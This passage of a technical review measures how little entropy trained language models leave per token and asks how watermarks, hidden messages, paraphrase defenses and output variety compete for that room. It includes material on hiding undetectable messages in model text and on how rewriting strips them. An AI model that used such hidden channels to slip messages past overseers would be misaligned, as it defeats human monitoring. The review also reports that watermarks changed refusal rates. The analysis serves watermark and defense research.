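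The main models were Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), and the tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and writing without certain banned words. After instruction training, the branching factor was usually two to five times lower. At the start of a reply it could be ten times lower, falling from about 12 to 1.2 (3.6 to 0.26 bits per token), but on ordinary tasks the gap was that large only at the start. In a separate series of published models, the branching factor for whole stories was 4.05 before the later training, 2.35 after the model had learned to imitate good answers, and 2.17 after training on human preferences, an overall fall from 2.0 to 1.1 bits per token.

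These values are lower bounds because 50 samples miss many rare wordings. They also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so comparisons are most reliable between versions of the same model.

### Stories, mathematics and code

Cheng and colleagues measured newer models, released in 2024 and 2025, using 100 replies to each of 100 prompts per task. They switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Each cell gives the branching factor before and after instruction training, then the total entropy of an average reply after that training, converted to bits.

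| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.23 to 1.16 (58 bits) | 5.31 to 1.51 (156 bits) | 4.98 to 1.15 (82 bits) |
| Code | 2.08 to 1.21 (117 bits) | 4.96 to 1.27 (182 bits) | 3.24 to 1.04 (23 bits) |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 to 1.55 (162 bits) | 7.80 to 2.53 (271 bits) | 9.49 to 1.71 (740 bits) |
| Stories | 4.03 to 2.11 (655 bits) | 8.24 to 3.07 (680 bits) | 8.68 to 2.16 (1,287 bits) |

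Gemma's rate is 1.11 bits per token for stories and 0.057 for code, so 20 bits take 18 tokens of a story or about 350 tokens of code. Gemma's average code answer is roughly 400 tokens long, barely above this theoretical minimum, and practical detectors need several times more.

Lower entropy per token doesn't always mean lower total entropy. After training, Gemma's branching factor for stories fell by three-quarters, but the total entropy of an average story rose by 29% because the trained model wrote much longer stories. The base model often treated the prompt as a short text to finish.

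Larger models also have little entropy when they write code. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (May 2026) measured two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, on seven programming tasks. Both averaged less than 0.15 bits of entropy per token when they wrote in CUDA, a common language for graphics chips. Entropy was 1.6 to 1.7 times higher when the same tasks called for a much rarer code format, probably because the models were less sure how to write it rather than because it allows more good programs.

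Reasoning models are similarly predictable. On science and technology exam questions, at a temperature of 0.6, Yang and colleagues found a branching factor of 1.23 for two DeepSeek reasoning models built on Llama, compared with 1.28 and 1.31 for ordinary instruction-trained Llama models. The reasoning models write more, but their values were also lower when the team compared texts cut to the same length, so length doesn't explain the difference. A long reply can still contain many bits in total. A branching factor of 1.23 is about 0.30 bits per token, or about 300 bits over 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

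All these figures come from open models, whose token probabilities anyone can read. For closed models, watermark detection rates provide indirect evidence. The rates OpenAI published in October 2026 were much higher for passages on psychology than on mathematics, which fits the pattern in the table.

### How entropy changes as a text grows

In most of the tasks that Yang and colleagues studied, the branching factor fell as the reply got longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters that gave the model no topic. To find out why, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and instruction-trained models, so instruction training sets the level of the branching factor but doesn't cause the decline.

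Some of the decline may come from models having more text to predict from. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that as the preceding text gets longer, models can predict a growing share of the next tokens in human-written English almost perfectly.

Surprising information has the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues gave models a plan for a search-and-rescue drone, followed by a report either that the drone had entered the target room as planned or that smoke had filled the room. The branching factor of the next step was higher after the smoke report, though the effect was small in the models with the heaviest later training.

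A few words can also lower the branching factor. In another experiment, a large base model wrote most of the text, but a small instruction-trained model supplied a single word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. After a few such words, mostly near the start, the base model's output became much more predictable. The team concludes that instruction training mainly uses stock openings such as "Sure" to steer a model toward predictable text that the base model could already produce.

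A long reply from an instruction-trained model can keep adding entropy at a fairly steady rate. Cheng and colleagues compared long and short replies to the same prompt and found that base models' longer replies usually had less entropy per token. Instruction training weakened or reversed this tendency in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. When Qwen wrote code, the correlation between length and entropy per token rose from −0.41 to 0.61 after instruction training.

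### Comparing models with people

In *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked six open models for tweet-style comments. At temperature 1, the entropy ranged from 0.62 bits per token for Llama 2 to 2.06 for Qwen2. Human tweets, measured with Llama 2, had 2.95 bits per token, nearly five times as many as Llama 2's own text.

This comparison exaggerates how much more freely people choose their words. Llama 2 has no access to what a writer plans to say, so the 2.95 bits include uncertainty about the topic and the writer's opinions. A writer who has already decided what to say has fewer choices left.

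A higher temperature can close the entropy gap between model and human text, but the resulting text isn't necessarily good. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 increased Llama 3's entropy from 0.89 to 3.83 bits per token, well above that of human tweets. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from 2.1 to 15.2. Some of the extra entropy probably came from wordings that a reader would find worse, which don't count as freedom among equally good outputs.

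### Losing entropy without losing slack

A request for a random whole number from 1 to 100 has 100 equally good answers, or 6.6 bits of slack. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for such a number 200 times, and 78% of the answers were 42. Even if the other answers were spread evenly over the remaining 99 numbers, the entropy of the model's answers would be only 2.2 bits. The slack is still 6.6 bits, because the other 99 numbers are as good an answer as 42.

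A model can often describe alternatives it rarely produces. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 trials. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right percentages. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible result. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 for single answers and 0.03 for descriptions. A random number generator can then draw from the description, which restores the entropy without retraining the model. Verbalized sampling works similarly.

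Describing a distribution is easy when the prompt gives the percentages, but harder for opinion surveys, where the model has to estimate them. On 100 questions from US surveys, the error was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 different people and 0.22 when it described the whole population's answers in one reply. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions reduced the error of the individual answers by 21%.

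Raising the temperature was no substitute, because on some tasks the natural logarithms of the top two answers' probabilities differed by more than 14. A 70–30 split requires a difference of only 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2.

The team could also restore some of the entropy by adding only part of the weight change from instruction training to a Qwen base model. The error was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. Using less of the change makes the answers more varied, but presumably also makes the model worse at following instructions.

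### Whether only the wording narrows

Few users would mind if training removed only differences in wording. In *BODHI* (August 2026), Saha, Sharma and colleagues tested whether it does, using 235 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They collected about 20,000 solutions from a range of leading models, keeping those with the right final answer. A language model split the solutions into steps and merged the steps that meant the same thing. This produced a tree for each question, with a branch wherever solutions took different approaches.

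They then took the start of a solution and three possible next steps from the tree. Two expressed the same idea in different words, and the third took a different approach. For each pair, they compared the average log-probability per token, so that longer steps weren't penalized. If the typical token probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, for example, the model's choice counts as a split of two-thirds to one-third, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits.

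Reinforcement learning narrows a model's ideas as well as its wording. Models trained this way had stronger preferences, both among approaches and among wordings, than models trained only to imitate another model's solutions. They also explored fewer branches when they wrote freely.

However, the branches that these models neglected were still in the trees, and each came from a solution with the right answer. The models' entropy fell, but most of the freedom to choose among good solutions presumably remained. Some solutions may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the trees could overstate the number of good approaches. Part of the drop in entropy also didn't hurt users, since reinforcement learning made models better at avoiding illegal moves in a separate test with mazes.

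Yang and colleagues suggest that the alternatives may be worse, but their experiment provides little evidence about slack. They cut off a reasoning model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens and had it write new endings. Accuracy dropped sharply, especially after the 200-token cut, and they concluded that departing late from the original answer does harm. But if the new endings come from the same probabilities as the old ones, they should be just as accurate on average, and something else must explain the drop, such as which answers the team started from.

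Higher entropy doesn't guarantee more useful variety either. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, trained models on science questions with either ordinary reinforcement learning or self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. Self-distillation left more entropy per token, but the extra entropy didn't help the model solve more problems. With 16 attempts per question, a self-distilled Qwen3-8B solved 78.7% of the questions, compared with 83.6% after reinforcement learning. A watermark could still use that entropy, because detection doesn't depend on whether a choice changes the answer.

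### Which uses need entropy and which need slack

Distortion-free watermarks, perfectly secure hidden messages and random sampling all leave the model's probabilities unchanged, so low entropy limits them. When Gemma writes code, there is almost no entropy for them to use.

Other uses can change the model's probabilities, so they are limited only by slack, the range of equally good outputs. A biased watermark can favour good wordings that the model seldom writes, if there is some way to recognise them. Someone hiding a message can do the same if nobody is checking the text's statistics. A developer who wants variety can change the prompt or the training. A developer who wants a consistent style is aiming for low entropy, and needs slack only when choosing which style to train.

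The paraphrase defense also depends on this freedom, since the paraphraser needs another good wording to switch to. But low entropy in the original model helps the defense, because it leaves less room for messages that no statistical test can detect.

### Measuring slack directly

To measure a model's freedom among equally good outputs, researchers would have to collect a wide range of replies to the same request. The replies should come from human writers and from several models, including base models, with varied prompts and temperatures. People who don't know where each reply came from would then judge whether it serves the request as well as the model's usual answer.

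The judgements could then give an estimate of the number of good replies. Suppose a program chooses evenly among 64 versions of the shop reply and the judges accept a quarter of them. Then about 16 versions are good, which is 4 bits of slack. If the program favours some versions, each accepted reply counts as 1/p, where p is its probability, and each rejected one counts as zero. The average of these values over all samples estimates the number of good replies that the program can write. For long texts, a few very improbable replies would dominate the average, so the method would work best on single sentences and short answers.

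Researchers have already done parts of this measurement. Saha and colleagues sampled widely and grouped solutions by meaning, for about $3,000 in model fees, but they judged quality by the final answer. Estimates from the translation networks described earlier put the freedom in a single sentence at tens of bits, but those networks relied on annotators' own lists of acceptable phrases. Blind judging would not remove people's preference for familiar text, so researchers should also check whether readers can use each reply equally well, for instance by asking them when the shop closes after they read it.

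## Whether one use takes room from another

Under the budget inequality, a reliably watermarked story could keep nearly all its variety, but several common watermarks remove far more than necessary.

### Trading variety for quality

In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) treat most token-level watermarks as solutions to the same optimization problem. The key gives every token a score g, and the watermark replaces the model's probabilities p with new probabilities q. Because the detector checks for high scores, the designer chooses q to maximize the average score while keeping distortion below a limit.

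The limit on distortion can apply under every key (a hard constraint) or only to the average over all keys (a soft constraint). Under a hard constraint on the KL divergence from p, the best q is exactly the red-green formula, p × exp(δg). Distortion-free marks such as Gumbel-max meet the strictest soft constraint, since their average over keys equals p.

Under a soft constraint, a mark wastes any randomness that remains once the key is fixed. Suppose "shop" scores higher under key A, "store" scores higher under key B, and the model picks evenly between them under both keys. Always picking "shop" under A and "store" under B would raise the score and keep the average over the two keys even. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that when scores come from a continuous range, a mark with no leftover randomness is always among the best. With such a mark, the model gives the same reply whenever the prompt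 and key are the same. A hard mark leaves more randomness. If only "store" is green and δ = 2, an even split becomes 88–12 in favor of "store", which still has 0.53 bits of entropy.

To compare watermarks fairly, the team adjusted each one until a detector found 95% of watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of 100 everyday questions 100 times, in 200 tokens, and measured how many short word sequences the answers to the same question shared. They measured quality by the text's perplexity under a larger Qwen model. The watermarks that preserved quality best tended to leave the least variety. Soft watermarks, including Gumbel-max, had the best quality and the most repetition.

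A soft mark gets its evidence from randomness the model already had, whereas a hard mark uses only part of that randomness and has to favour words with lower probability under the model to become equally detectable. The comparison covers only a handful of marks, and low perplexity means predictable text, which isn't always better. But when Gloaguen and colleagues measured quality by accuracy on coding and mathematics problems, a soft mark again gave the best combination of quality and detection.

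A designer can also choose a point between these extremes, as Meta did by giving TextSeal two keys. For an even choice between two words, the keys select the same word half the time. Otherwise, the word depends on which key the sampler happens to use. By default, the sampler uses the second key 10% of the time, which keeps an average of 0.23 bits of the original 1 bit random. Using both keys equally often raises this to 0.5 bits but makes the watermark harder to detect.

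Sander and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying how often TextSeal used the second key and how many tournament rounds SynthID-Text used. TextSeal was easier to detect at every level of variety they compared. Giving more weight to high-entropy tokens improved detection further without changing the text, so a better detector can reduce the trade-off.

Watermarks based on the meaning of sentences reduce variety by rejecting some of the sentences the model would naturally write. Sun and colleagues, who designed HammingMark, call this semantic narrowing and measure it by the share of natural sentences that the watermark excludes. If the watermark keeps a share s, the KL divergence from the model's normal distribution is log₂(1/s) bits. HammingMark needs 2.2 candidates per sentence, which implies a divergence of at most about 1.1 bits. SimMark, the most efficient earlier watermark in their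 comparison, needs about 8, which implies up to 3.0 bits.

HammingMark compares each sentence with the one before, so it also makes changes of subject less likely. They can still happen, because its eight-bit code is coarse enough that sentences with quite different meanings can pass.

### When the same key comes up again

A watermark can preserve the model's probabilities for a single token, for a whole reply, or for any number of replies taken together. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the existing distortion-free watermarks it examines preserve them for a whole reply but not for any number of replies together. They fail when the sampler uses the same key in the same context more than once, which the paper calls a key collision.

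If a model is equally likely to write "shop" or "store", two unmarked replies use the same word half the time. Two Gumbel-max replies with the same key and context always use the same word, although each reply on its own is still equally likely to use either. If a key gives a word probability q, two replies written with that key both use the word with probability q². The average of q² over all keys is larger than the square of the average q whenever q varies between keys, and q must vary for there to be a mark.

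Wu and colleagues measured the effect of watermarking on summaries and translations, using 1,000 prompts with 100 replies each. For each prompt, they compared the average scores of watermarked and unmarked replies. They also tested their own beta watermark, which shuffles the vocabulary, lines up the tokens' probabilities in that order, and gives the second half of the total probability a weight of 1 − β instead of 0.5. The watermark is strongest at β = 0 and has no effect at β = 0.5. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. The detection rates come from a separate text-writing test with a false-positive rate of 1%.

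| Mark | Perplexity gap, summaries | BLEU gap, translations | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two unmarked sets) | 0.30 | 0.77 | – |
| Beta, β = 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Beta, β = 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 89% |
| Beta, β = 0 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 95% |
| Red-green, δ = 1 | 0.55 | 1.47 | 77% |
| Red-green, δ = 2 | 2.08 | 3.78 | 99% |
| Gumbel-max | 1.89 | 5.64 | Not in this test |

The large gaps for Gumbel-max can arise even if its replies are no worse. If all 100 replies to a prompt are the same, their average is one reply's score, which varies much more by chance than an average of 100 different scores. The variance of the gap is then 1.01 times that of a single reply's score, instead of 0.02 times for two unmarked sets. This alone would make the typical gap about 7.1 times as large, or 5.5 BLEU points, close to the 5.64 that Wu and colleagues measured. Users lose nothing unless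 they ask for another version, in which case they get the same reply again.

A company could avoid collisions by using a new key for every reply, but its detector would then have to try every key. With M keys, a false-positive rate of p per key becomes 1 − (1 − p)^M overall, so a 1% rate becomes 63% with 100 keys. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys has to stay limited. But the company could instead offset the extra false positives by requiring stronger evidence, about 20 extra bits for a million keys. The larger problem is computation, because the detector would have to score each text a million times.

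### Two marks in one text

Several large companies now watermark their models' text, so a text that one model writes and another rewords may receive two watermarks. *Lost in Overlap* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to both in texts of up to 128 tokens, using red-green watermarks and related methods.

The outcome depended mainly on how strong the second mark was. Detectors usually found a strong second mark, but it usually erased the first, which survived more often when the text was rewritten without adding a mark. A weak second mark did less damage to the first but often went undetected. In some translation tests, adding a second mark made the first easier to detect, perhaps because the two marks happened to favour similar words. That could lead a detector to credit the text to the wrong company.

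Luo and colleagues describe this as competition between the marks. Their evidence is that detectors found a weak red-green mark in 99.9% of newly written texts, but in only about 20% of texts where the model added it while rewording text that already had another red-green mark. But rewording also leaves a model less freedom than writing something new. To isolate the effect of the first mark, the researchers would need to compare these texts with rewordings of unmarked text.

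The first mark mostly disappears because the second model replaces the words that carried it, which would happen however much entropy the text had. Two marks that a sampler adds at the same time can both survive. For example, the sampler could use one key for odd-numbered tokens and another for even-numbered ones. Each detector would then score only its own tokens, so it would need about twice as much text.

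### How marks affect trained behaviour

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid false claims, and a watermark can disturb both. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested red-green and Gumbel-max marks on four small models at temperature 1. Both marks lowered the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and red-green marks lowered them more.

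The effect on refusals varied by model. Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a Python process, rose by 14.2% with the red-green mark and 43.5% with Gumbel-max. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests (down 7.0% and 9.1%) but gave more unsafe answers (up 1.2% and 3.9%). Refusals of harmless requests hardly changed in the Llama and Mistral models.

The red-green result arises because the key assigns words to lists without regard to their meaning, so a word that would begin a refusal can land on the red list while a harmful continuation lands on the green one. The Gumbel-max result is more surprising because, averaged over keys, this mark can't change how often a model refuses. Verma and colleagues point out that it still restricts the randomness of each reply.

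A single fixed key could also cause a consistent shift. The mark's random numbers depend on the last few tokens, and chat software often puts the same tokens just before every reply, so the first word of every reply may get the same random numbers. If those numbers happen to favour a word that begins a refusal, refusals will rise across all conversations. This is a conjecture, but researchers could check it by repeating the test with many keys.

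In their multilingual test of TextSeal, Sander and colleagues found almost the same refusal rate in marked answers (0.7%) as in unmarked ones (0.6%). However, the test used ordinary questions, which seldom bring a model close to refusing, so it could have missed the kind of shift that Verma and colleagues found.

To repair the damage, Verma and colleagues generate two to four marked replies and keep the one that a reward model rates highest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the best of two replies is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four 1.03. This gain offsets any smaller loss from the mark. With four samples, all four models were at least about as truthful as without a mark. With two samples, detection barely changed. For Llama with Gumbel-max, for example, the detector missed 3.3% of marked texts, up from 2.5%.

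This comparison favours the marked models, because the unmarked ones wrote only one reply per request. Picking the best of four unmarked replies would presumably have raised their scores too. The comparison therefore shows that extra computation can outweigh the damage from marking, but it doesn't show that the damage is gone.

The remedy also needs the four replies to differ. Ordinary Gumbel-max would produce the same reply four times, so Verma and colleagues replaced its last step with a random draw. This removed the guarantee that the average probabilities stay unchanged. Choosing one of the four replies uses little of the model's freedom, at most 2 bits.

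### Marks that leave the text looking random

A sampler can avoid these repetitions by using new random numbers for every reply, as long as the detector has some other way to recognise the numbers. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) give the sampler a new string of bits each time. Every string has the same hidden structure, which someone with the key can recognise even after some of the bits have changed. They call a set of such strings a pseudorandom code.

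The sampler has to link the words to the bits without changing the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "shop" a probability of 0.8 and "store" 0.2. When the next bit is 1, the sampler always writes "shop". When it is 0, the sampler writes "shop" 60% of the time and "store" 40%. Since 0 and 1 are equally common, "shop" still appears 80% of the time. A detector that reads "shop" as 1 and "store" as 0 recovers the right bit 70% of the time. It would always be right with an even split between the words, but only 51% of the time with a 99–1 split.

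Christ and Gunn build in the hidden structure using groups of positions listed in the key. The bits in each group add up to an even number, apart from a few deliberate errors. In unmarked text, a group's sum is even half the time. If each group has three bits and the detector misreads 10% of the bits, the sum in marked text is even 76% of the time. With 100 groups, that is about five standard deviations above chance. But if the detector misreads 30% of the bits, as with the 80–20 split, the sum is even only 53% of the time, and reaching five standard deviations takes more than 6,000 groups.

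Small groups survive errors better, but they are easier for an outsider to find. A string of 1,000 bits has only about 166 million possible groups of three, few enough for a computer to test one by one. Christ and Gunn therefore let the size of the groups grow slowly with the length of the string. The deliberate errors stop an outsider from finding the groups by solving equations. This is easy when all the equations are correct, but cryptographers believe it is practically impossible when a random share of them are wrong.

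If that belief is right, no efficient program without the key can distinguish the strings from coin tosses, however many it is given. Nor can it distinguish marked replies from unmarked ones, so by any practical test they are equally varied and equally good. Such a mark is called undetectable, although someone with the key can still detect it. Gloaguen and colleagues note that their framework, in which quality and variety trade off, doesn't cover fully cryptographic marks like this one.

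### Why the budget inequality still holds

Even an undetectable mark uses some of the model's variety, because the budget inequality counts what the text reveals to someone who has the key. Suppose a text contains 100 choices between two equally likely words, coded as 0 and 1, and the key lists 20 independent groups of choices whose sums must be even. If we ignore the deliberate errors, someone with the key can rule out all but 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, so the mark has used 20 bits and left 80. An unmarked text meets all 20 conditions about once in a million times, and 20 bits is the minimum given earlier for that false-alarm rate.

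A mark that uses 20 of 100 bits leaves 2⁸⁰ possible texts, about a million billion billion, so nobody reading the replies will notice the loss. Gumbel-max with one fixed key leaves only one text for each prompt, so it uses all 100 bits for a mark that needs only 20. Much of the conflict between marking and variety therefore comes from how particular marks work, not from a shortage of bits.

The theorem about key collisions still holds. The same hidden structure recurs over many replies, so an observer with unlimited computing power could eventually find it. Christ and Gunn's method protects only against observers with realistic computing power.

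### How much entropy these marks need

Christ and Gunn prove that their detector works on any text with sufficiently high entropy, even if someone randomly changes a fixed share of the bits, as long as that share is below half. Like any other mark, theirs needs at least 20 bits to limit false alarms to one in a million, and the example of the groups shows why uneven choices push the requirement much higher. The average coding answer from Gemma 3 12B has about 23 bits, so an undetectable mark would have little chance of working there.

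Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, argue that no earlier undetectable mark was practical. Their objection to Christ and Gunn is that real edits to a text don't behave like independent random errors in a string of bits. They propose two marks. The theoretical one is provably undetectable under a cryptographic assumption. The practical one has no such proof but allows much more variety than an earlier scheme.

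In that earlier scheme, the key is a long loop of random numbers. The sampler starts at a random point and moves forward one place per token, so a loop of 100 places allows at most 100 different replies to a prompt. In Wang and Shang's practical mark, the sampler jumps ahead by a random number of places, from 1 to d. With d = 2, a reply of 50 tokens can follow 100 × 2⁵⁰ paths, or about 10¹⁷. Many paths lead to the same text, so the number of different replies is smaller and still depends on the model's entropy.

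The detector searches for the path that best fits the text. With more paths, an unmarked text is more likely to fit one by accident, so detection requires stronger evidence. The search is still fast because the detector builds the best path one token at a time instead of testing each path separately.

### One payload with two purposes

A pseudorandom code can carry a message as well as a watermark. The decoder returns the message if it finds the hidden structure, and otherwise reports that there is none, so recovering a message is also evidence of where the text came from. Christ and Gunn point out that the same construction can be used for both multi-bit watermarking and steganography.

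One payload that serves two purposes can also need fewer bits than two separate payloads. Suppose a company gives each of its 4,096 customers a random 32-bit account number. Only about one in a million possible numbers belongs to a customer, so if the decoder reads a random number from an unmarked text, it will almost never get a valid one. The 32 bits identify the customer (12 bits) and limit false alarms to about one in a million (20 bits). A separate yes-or-no mark with the same false-alarm rate would need another 20 bits, for a total of 52.

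Users who can't detect the mark can't check whether the shared payload identifies only the company whose model wrote the text or also includes their account number. Christ and Gunn consider undetectability essential for steganography but less clearly necessary for watermarking, where small visible changes may be acceptable if quality stays high. They still prefer undetectable watermarks because nobody can test how a watermark affects quality in every possible application.

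### The order of the choices

Whether two uses conflict sometimes depends on which is applied last. A company that paraphrases its model's replies to remove hidden messages can still watermark them through the paraphraser's sampler, so that no later step removes the watermark.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a late mark has to be fairly strong. The paraphraser must keep the meaning, so it has fewer choices than the original writer. Whoever controls the paraphraser's sampler could use those choices to hide a new message, so the company would need to check that sampler as well.

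The seed checks described earlier could cover this last step, because the key of a Gumbel-max watermark takes the place of a seed. A trusted server could use the key to check the tokens, and a detector could use it to look for the mark. For a mark with two keys, the server would also need a record of which key the sampler used for each token. If that record comes from a separate seed for each request, the company can combine verification, marking and some variety.

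If a company generates each reply's random numbers from a separate seed, it can publish that seed afterward without revealing the seeds of later replies, and anyone with access to the same model could recompute an unmarked reply to check it. A watermark key has to stay secret because it has to work for many texts, and anyone who had it could write text that looks marked or avoid the mark. Checking a marked reply therefore requires someone whom the company trusts with its key.

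### Which uses conflict

The table covers all ten pairs of the five uses. "Untested" means that the studies described so far don't measure the pair directly.

| Pair of uses | Result | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark and variety | Can share | The mark needs new randomness for each reply; with a fixed key they conflict |
| Watermark and hidden message | Can share | One code can serve as both |
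| Watermark and rewriting | Can share | The mark has to come last; if it comes first they conflict |
| Watermark and consistent character | Conflict | Marks changed refusals and truthfulness; the effect on tone is untested |
| Hidden message and variety | Can share | An encrypted message can replace the sampler's random numbers |
| Hidden message and rewriting | Conflict | Rewriting removes messages in the wording, but some in the meaning survive |
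| Hidden message and consistent character | Untested | A firmer style should leave fewer bits for the message |
| Rewriting and variety | Can share | The paraphraser has to choose at random |
| Rewriting and consistent character | Untested | Paraphrases still show which model wrote the original, but may not preserve a trained character |
| Variety and consistent character | Conflict | A choice can't be both fixed and random, though a fixed tone may allow varied ideas |

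### Testing every use on one model

None of these studies combines all five uses on one model. Verma and colleagues come closest, with watermarks, trained behaviour and repeated sampling in the same experiment, but they leave out hidden messages and rewriting.

A fuller experiment could start with an open model, whose probabilities the researchers can read. They would train one copy to have a distinct character and leave another unchanged. Each copy would write with and without a watermark, a hidden message, a prompt designed to increase variety, and a final rewrite. These five choices, with two settings each, make 32 combinations. The researchers would also try the watermark before and after the rewrite, and use several keys so that the result didn't depend on a single one.

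For each combination, they would measure how often a detector finds the mark at a fixed false-positive rate, how many bits of the message the recipient recovers, and how many different ideas appear in 100 replies. They would also measure how often a classifier recognises the character and how often the model refuses harmless requests and harmful ones. People who don't know which settings produced a reply would judge its quality.

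The tasks should range from short code to long stories, because the budget inequality predicts different results for them. A 20-bit mark and a separate 32-bit message can't both work reliably in a code answer with 23 bits of freedom, but they should hardly affect each other in a story with 650. A conflict over bits should fade as texts get longer, so if a mark weakens the character just as much in long stories as in short answers, the cause must be something other than a lack of room.
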